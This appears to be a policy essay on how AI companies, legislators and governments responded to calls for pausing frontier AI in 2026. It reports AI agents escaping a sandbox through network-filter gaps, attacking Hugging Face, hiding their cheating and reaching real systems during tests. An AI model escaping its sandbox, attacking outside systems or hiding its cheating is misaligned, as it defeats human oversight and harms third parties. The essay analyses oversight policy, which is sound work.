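Coxon thought that OpenAI carries on because many people there have not really absorbed what is at stake. People at Anthropic, in his view, understand the stakes but carry on because they believe that nobody else will act responsibly and so they must get there first. He thought that a private company should not take such a gamble, and that trying to solve alignment at top speed makes sense only for someone extraordinarily confident that there is no better way.

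He was optimistic about agreements between American companies, which he thought the Hugging Face attack had made easier to reach. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, and said that doing so might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

Coxon's main new evidence was about what his colleagues believe. He revealed no document or hidden incident. That evidence counts against the theory that the warnings are marketing, but it doesn't show that the fears are correct.

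Evan Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was right about those beliefs. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and was not clearly on track to have one. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Hubinger said this publicly while still in his job. His reply is stronger evidence than the resignation, because he leads the relevant research and could easily have stayed silent. Leo Gao of OpenAI had taken a similar position in July, saying that people must slow the race in order to survive.

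Hubinger and Gao agree with much of Coxon's diagnosis but have stayed. An alignment researcher who leaves loses access to the models that most need study, and the company may hire a less worried replacement. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, so he had less reason to stay.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after Coxon resigned. His reasons were the Hugging Face attack and the drastically faster progress of AI since about the summer, which he attributed to AI helping to build its successors. He wanted every frontier company to act as if its own agents had been responsible for the attack, and admitted that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

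His plan has three steps. First, embedded evaluators, such as METR's staff, would check how a company trains its models as well as the finished products, and report incidents. Democracies would then coordinate with each other, and global coordination would follow. Antitrust law generally stops competitors from agreeing to hold back products, so companies would need government help to set some of the common limits.

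Anthropic committed only to the first step, the one it could take alone. This would give evaluators a permanent presence instead of a short visit by invitation, like METR's to OpenAI. Altman agreed the same day and also promised evaluators. Musk agreed too, but made no promises. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres.

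### OpenAI's training pause

OpenAI had already paused some training in August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). That month the company also said it would slow the development of Astra because of cybersecurity risks, but it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

On 20 September another OpenAI agent, which was supposed to look up information inside a sandbox, escaped through a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's training already penalised this kind of escape. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reports that a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. In July OpenAI had taken about a week to notice an escape.

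OpenAI suspended training and testing of its newest models and stopped using them internally with tools, but kept ChatGPT running. The company said it would abandon the affected training run and start a new one, and that more pauses might follow. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) points out that OpenAI's security upgrades after July had not been enough. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, with internet access blocked (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026).

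OpenAI did halt frontier training, as protesters had wanted for three years, but the company itself decided when the halt began, what it covered and when it was safe to continue.

### October 2026: three safety researchers lose their jobs

On 1 October, the day OpenAI resumed training, news broke that it had fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI alleged that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

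The three safety researchers OpenAI fired denied mishandling information. They wrote in an open letter that OpenAI's statements about them had made former colleagues "afraid to speak" (Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026)). OpenAI replied that they had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026)).

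Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what information was shared. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can have a legitimate reason to fire someone and still frighten its other employees by doing so. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to managers. It does not expressly protect those who take confidential material to a nonprofit, which is what OpenAI alleges happened. This is why the signatories of the 2024 letter wanted companies to give employees a way to raise concerns with an independent body.

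### November 2026: a speed limit of 14 days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He also said postponing Anthropic's next pretraining run by at least six weeks would allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would need to copy it.

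Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build others, but only "as an experiment". In the same essay, Amodei recommends that a law initially set this wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of the shortest he recommends for everybody, although The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's wait may lengthen.

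Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate what the measures would achieve. The figures for the waiting periods assume that developers apply the periods to one model after another.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
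| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By contrast, in Lifland's model, the six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods until the run starts. A waiting period achieves more because it slows the research itself and applies again with each new model. Researchers can still use the previous model during the wait, though, so a 14-day wait sets them back less than 14 days.

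These estimates are very uncertain, but they show why the longer delay matters less and how far Anthropic is from the pause Lifland wants.

### Promises and who can check them

| Promise | Date | What has been done | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a fifth of its computing power for superalignment | July 2023 | OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic: stop training if safeguards fall short | September 2023 | Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026 | Anthropic |
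| Anthropic: embedded evaluators | 12 September 2026 | Evaluators had begun work by late November | The evaluators, while Anthropic lets them in |
| OpenAI: embedded evaluators | 12 September 2026 | METR had spent six days there before the promise | The evaluators, while OpenAI lets them in |
| OpenAI: suspend frontier training | 25 September 2026 | It resumed after 11 days | OpenAI |
| Anthropic: delay its next pretraining run | 30 November 2026 | The start has moved to January | Anthropic and its evaluators |
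| Anthropic: wait 14 days before using a new model to improve others | 30 November 2026 | It applies to future frontier models | Anthropic and its evaluators |
| Anthropic: hold back new advanced models | 30 November 2026 | It has paused general release | Anyone |

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports the last promise. This promise is the only one the public can check directly, because a company cannot sell a model in secret. But Anthropic can still use an unreleased model in-house to build the next one.

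The 14-day promise depends on someone judging whether a model "advances the frontier" and whether a project is aimed at capabilities or safety. Evaluators would need employee-like access, rather than a visitor's, to read the usage records and question those judgements.

The companies released models quickly throughout the autumn. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in Artificial Analysis's ranking on 28 October. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and by 17 November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first. On 18 November Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks.

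These releases look bad for companies whose leaders had called for pacing, but they are a delayed measure because a company may have trained a model months before selling it. Anthropic's postponed run could not have affected what it sold in the autumn. Amodei had also warned that progress would "still seem fast". If pacing works, gaps between comparable advances should widen in 2027. By early December, no evidence available outside the companies showed that pacing had worked.

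### Whether the companies can police themselves

Karpf objects to embedded evaluators partly because of money, as described earlier, but more because they lack authority. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. Karpf also thinks existing regulators could do more, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who wants the commission to hold AI companies liable for harm.

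METR's work at OpenAI provides evidence both for and against METR's independence. METR published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, and an auditor under the company's influence would probably have avoided doing so. But OpenAI set the scope of the work and could redact the report, and METR admitted that its wish to encourage future cooperation had affected its editing.

Amodei answered part of the criticism in November, when he proposed a law that would require every frontier company to admit evaluators and let the government block dangerous training runs. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which he also wanted companies to remain liable for negligence even when they had complied with AI regulations. A company hoping to escape outside control would not ask for this. Until such a law passes, though, Karpf is right that Anthropic can end the arrangement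 when it likes.

### Whether slowing down protects the leaders

The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic. Limits on every developer could keep the leading companies ahead, but if Anthropic slowed down alone, its rivals and the developers of free models would catch up.

Amodei practically concedes this when he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He has a reason to want this, since companies and governments are more likely to accept limits that let them keep their position. But an agreement that persuades the leaders to join will look unfair to everyone behind them.

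### Whether pacing is enough

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares the companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the only sensible response is to stop the car. In September he thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50, but after the 14-day promise he revised this to 85.

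Amodei replies that authoritarian states would build AI first, the world would lose AI's benefits, and careful developers can make the risk very small. Häggström's comparison assumes that nobody can see the edge, but Amodei thinks researchers can see some of what lies ahead from today's models, and that developing AI slowly gives them time to look.

Lifland accepts that China is a problem but would still pause AI research as soon as possible. He would use the pause to show China that the United States is serious and to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in the United States alone can't be enough.

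They disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That is a sensible target if researchers are close to a solution, but Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence makes it hard to believe that they are close. Mowshowitz adds that even Anthropic's idea of good practice is "woefully inadequate", so encouraging other companies to copy it will not make them safe.

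### What moved the companies

Incidents are the best-supported explanation for why companies slowed down. OpenAI stopped training after its agents escaped, and Amodei named the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for pacing. According to 北京商报, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and suspended non-essential training after discovering that its own models had reached real systems during tests. In each case, the company acted within weeks and cited the incident.

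The employees' effect is harder to separate from that of the incidents. Amodei's essay came out four days after Coxon's resignation, but Berkowitz did not think it was necessarily a direct response, and a three-part plan with a new company commitment probably took longer than that to prepare. Coxon may have influenced the essay's timing or reception more than its content. The best evidence that employees can change a company's behaviour is still from 2024, when OpenAI dropped its exit terms soon after people began to defy them publicly.

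There is little sign that protests affected the pace of training. The marchers asked companies to promise to pause if everyone else did, but no company had made a binding promise by early December.

During OpenAI's restructuring, two attorneys general used their authority over charities to secure safety powers for its nonprofit, but no regulator had similar authority over how fast a company trains its models. Fear of lawsuits may make executives more careful, although neither Amodei nor OpenAI gave it as a reason for slowing down.

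Amodei describes a quieter pressure on companies, through hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in saying so, but the effect is plausible while there are only a few thousand such researchers and they are expensive to hire. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, and as AI takes over more of the research, a company will lose less when a worried employee leaves.

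## How governments, bills and elections took up the demand

A company can drop its promise to pause at any time, but it has to obey a law until the legislature changes it. On 3 September 2026, Sanders and Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, which Axios took as a sign that Sanders sees an audience for much more aggressive AI policy. By early December, Democrats had won both houses and other members of Congress had proposed weaker bills, but none of the bills, including Sanders and Casar's, had become law.

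### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar published a summary of their bill, then released the full text on 23 September. They narrowed the main definition between the two.

The summary by Sanders and Casar covered any system that matches people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the full text covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. This threshold is higher, because a system must outperform people rather than match them, and "most" is harder to reach than "a broad range".

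Today's best models probably meet the older definition. They write most of Anthropic's new code and have proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for generations, and the summary did not require a system to be good at everything. Selling them might have been a crime under the summary's wording.

It is harder to say whether today's models meet the newer definition. None of the six that Epoch AI tested reached the standard it sets for employees, which suggests that they do not. But the answer also depends on how a regulator counts. Suppose it drew up this invented list of 100 tasks:

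| Field | Tasks | Tasks on which the model beats people |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 40 | 38 |
| Mathematics | 20 | 18 |
| Law | 15 | 3 |
| Management | 15 | 2 |
| Sales | 10 | 1 |

The model wins 62 of the 100 tasks but comes out ahead in only two of the five fields, so a regulator would classify it as a superintelligence by counting tasks but not by counting fields. The choice of people to compare it with matters even more. A model has to be very good to beat lawyers at law, but a mediocre one can beat the average adult, who has never drafted a contract.

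The bill's other definition covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nobody can test for that directly, so a regulator would have to look for signs of it. The bill lists some as "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including a system's ability to deceive people, modify its own functions, or help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar describes a ban on systems with these characteristics, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for.

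The difference matters because OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating in July. If deceiving people is enough to make a system illegal, the bill would ban models that companies already use, regardless of the main definition.

The ban has no end date. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. It would also make companies strip weaker systems of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown or carrying out cyberattacks without permission. That may be harder than the sponsors assume, since an OpenAI model escaped in September even though the company had trained its models not to.

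The temporary pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, the same threshold PauseAI uses. It would begin at once and last until the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before developing a system and get approval before deploying it.

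The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gives some idea of how long this might take. Congress created the bureau in July 2010, it opened a year later, and the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013. If a president who dislikes regulation left the new department empty, the pause would stay in force. The quickest way for such a president to end it would be to appoint people friendly to the industry and have them write clear but lax rules.

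People who break the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Penalties this severe make the vague definitions a bigger problem. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. An engineer at Meridian could not be sure in advance whether a training run would produce a system that beats people at most tasks. The pause is much easier to obey because engineers can count operations.

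Finally, the bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through agreements, alliances and export controls. The pause at home would not depend on other countries agreeing.

### Who supports the bill, and what its critics say

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, thinks the present course will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Both went much further than the employees' July letter, which asked only for the means to slow down.

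The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that wants an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping, did not endorse the bill. Its head, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. He answered that no other industry sets its own limits based on its tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against relying on voluntary promises, but it does not address what China would do in the meantime.

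Sanders's better answer is that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev although they were adversaries. But Reagan was putting new missiles into Europe before the treaty, so the precedent supports talking to Xi more than it supports pausing before a deal.

The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress that struggled to pass much milder ones. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A day earlier, the Democrats Lori Trahan and Don Beyer had led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs in January 2027.

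### What the other bills could stop

The best known of the milder bills is the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the draft became a bill in seven weeks, which is fast for Congress.

The July version required the largest developers to publish information about their models, manage catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to independent audits. It also set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent checks on AI, supported the bill because he thinks fixed rules go out of date too quickly. In a statement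 collected by Capitol Releases, he called for a competitive market of verifiers that the government can rely on. These verifiers could identify dangers, but someone else would need the power to act on their findings.

Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, compares the new version with two other proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what else they add:

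- **The revised FRONTIER Act** contains no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have to judge danger without them.
- **The MONITOR Act**, by Senator Adam Schiff of California, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

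| Proposal | Could it stop a training run? | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, at once, from 10^25 operations | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Probably not | Yes, if the model is dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Probably not | Yes, until the regulator approves |
| SAFE AI Act | Possibly, by limiting the growth of capabilities | Yes, if the model is dangerous |

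The entries for training are uncertain because a power to block dangerous models might also cover models still in training or used only in-house. If it does not, the revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would have done nothing about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since OpenAI was still testing them.

The SAFE AI Act would turn much of Amodei's plan into law. Karpf's main objection to embedded evaluators was that a company could throw them out, but it could not throw out government evaluators. The liability clause would also give a company in Hugging Face's position a clearer claim for damages. But most of the measures would not take effect until 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed the act in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028, and Meridian could probably train more than one generation of models before then.

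All three give officials the power to stop something but let them decide whether to use it. None includes an automatic pause, so much depends on whom the president appoints.

### Trump's reasons, and conservatives who want limits

Trump objects to a slowdown mainly because he sees AI as a race that the United States is winning. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that America was far ahead of China and would stay there. He also opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Sanders, an opponent of Trump, guesses that he is mostly worried about the economic effects of a slowdown.

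The race argument assumes that the winner will be able to control what it builds. Amodei, Altman and Musk doubt this, although Trump expects their companies to win, and all three now want more government oversight than he does. Trump also told the assembly that he would rename AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. If the name caught on, a ban on superintelligence would sound like a ban on all chatbots.

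Trump has also tried to limit states' power to regulate AI. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Many Republicans disagree with him on this. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from his main budget bill.

The Missouri Republican Josh Hawley has gone further than most of his party. In September 2025, he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would give the Department of Energy 90 days to start a programme that tests the most powerful models for dangerous behaviour. Developers that refused to take part would be fined at least $1 million a day (LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). A year of the minimum fine would total $365 million, about 0.3% of what OpenAI raised in its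 record funding round, so the fine alone might not deter a company that expected a large reward for going ahead.

A year later, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But on the same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress could not agree on what to do and that Trump remained opposed to regulation.

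Steve Bannon, who signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, is the best-known conservative who wants it stopped. In September he and Sanders attended the same conference on AI, and both oppose new data centres. Most elected Republicans who favour limits want tests and audits. Their support could make a regulation bill bipartisan, but it adds few votes for a ban.

### Data centres bring the argument to town councils

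Most voters cannot influence a training run, but they can attend a council meeting about the data centre that will host it. Data centres need land, building permission, a lot of electricity and often water, and local or state officials can refuse or delay each of these. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion worth of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Delayed projects made up most of that total, and developers will still build some of them.

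Opponents of data centres usually object to electricity bills, water use, noise and secrecy, and seldom mention superintelligence. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centres after residents fought a project whose developer would not name the company that would use it. That same month the council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against bringing Project Blue, a large development, into the city, where it could have used city water. The developer redesigned the cooling system and continued the project outside the city limits.

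The Tucson case shows the limits of local opposition as a way to slow AI. A moratorium protects the town that passes it, but the developer can move to another county. AI development slows only if enough places refuse or the search for a new site takes a long time. That search could still delay a company short of computing power by months.

On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez backed the same plan in the House. He told reporters he feared that Congress was "totally unprepared" for the changes already under way, according to Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) summarises the bill's findings, which quote the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement on superintelligence.

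This is unusually direct evidence that the open letters reached legislators. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the sponsors also quote the developers. Musk said in December 2025 that he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could, and Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries slowed down too.

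Electricity bills had already decided some votes by then. In November 2025 two Democrats won seats on Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's main power company, after campaigning on rising bills in a state with many new data centres. The Associated Press and its polling partners also found that 53% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment in 2026, up from 41% a year earlier.

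### Campaign money and the midterms

The AI industry entered the 2026 campaign with far more money than its critics. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that may spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wanted light national rules to replace state laws, and it opposed candidates who had written strict state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored a New York law on frontier AI.

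Pro-safety groups raised less. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want safeguards on AI. Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, had helped set it up. The campaign was therefore partly a fight between AI companies, with people linked to OpenAI and Anthropic funding opposite sides. This lends some support to the suspicion that Anthropic wants rules that suit it, although most of the proposed rules would probably not apply to smaller developers.

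Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. That list does not include extinction or a pause. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. These could force companies to hand over documents about incidents that outsiders know of only from the companies' own reports.

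In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and the pro-safety ones did well. Both findings can be true, because a group's record depends on whom it chose to back. A group that supports 20 candidates who each had a 90% chance of winning anyway can expect 18 victories without changing any votes. In a year when one party does very well, a group that backed more of that party's candidates will also look more successful.

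Advertising also makes it hard to tell from election results what voters think about AI. Leading the Future's campaign against Bores attacked his past work for the data company Palantir and that company's contracts with immigration authorities. If the industry's strategists preferred to campaign on another subject, they probably did not think that defending fast AI development would win votes. But when a candidate wins despite such advertisements, the result does not show that voters share the candidate's views on AI.

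The election result matters for legislation, whatever caused it, because Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach the floor. That may remove the obstacle that held up eleven bills in the summer. According to Transformer, strong AI legislation has become much more likely. Trump can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so supporters need either his consent or many Republican votes. That favours a bill like the SAFE AI Act, which has at least one Republican backer, over a ban.

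Politicians looking ahead to the 2028 election acted before the results were in. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Governor Wes Moore of Maryland published a plan to regulate AI. A California law can affect the whole industry because most of the leading developers have their headquarters there.

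### London, New York and Paris ask for oversight

On 30 November 2026, the day that Altman and Amodei published their latest proposals, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI. In a statement from his office, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

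The G20 is a sensible forum because both the United States and China belong to it. But it works by consensus, so either country could block or weaken the compact, and G20 declarations are not binding. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This approach has the same problem as a company's promise of a conditional pause, because it depends on others agreeing first.

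On 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to persuade governments to meet his deadline.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the call contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. A shared alert would have been useful in July,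 when Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it, but OpenAI could not have sent one because it did not know either.

China has called for international rules on AI for years, but not for a pause. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 says AI should always remain under human control, much as Burnham does now. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and emphasised sharing the technology with poorer countries. Since 2023 China has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The government can therefore already stop some releases, a power the American bills would create in the US, but the rule does not cover models that companies use in-house.

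An American negotiator could not tell from any of this whether China would accept a limit on training. Its plan for a national network of data centres suggests it wants to catch up first. AI safety was on the agenda when Xi visited the White House in late September, and the California Democrat Ro Khanna urged both presidents to agree on "basic inspections and safety standards". Two months later, Guterres was still asking governments to write a framework.

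| Initiative | Part of the demand for a pause that it adopts | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A pause in the United States, then a worldwide ban | Treaties, alliances and export controls |
| Manchester Compact (Britain) | None | Human oversight, disclosure, independent checks |
| UN secretary-general's target | None | A risk framework and independent oversight within a year |
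| Paris Call | None | Testing "where appropriate", incident alerts |
| China's initiatives of 2023 and 2025 | None | Human control, cooperation, a new world organisation |

Burnham's principle that humans must always stay in control could eventually require more than oversight. It would mean that a company should not build its next model unless it can show that humans would control that model. Governments would have to agree on who judges this, and the compact's published aims do not yet name anyone.
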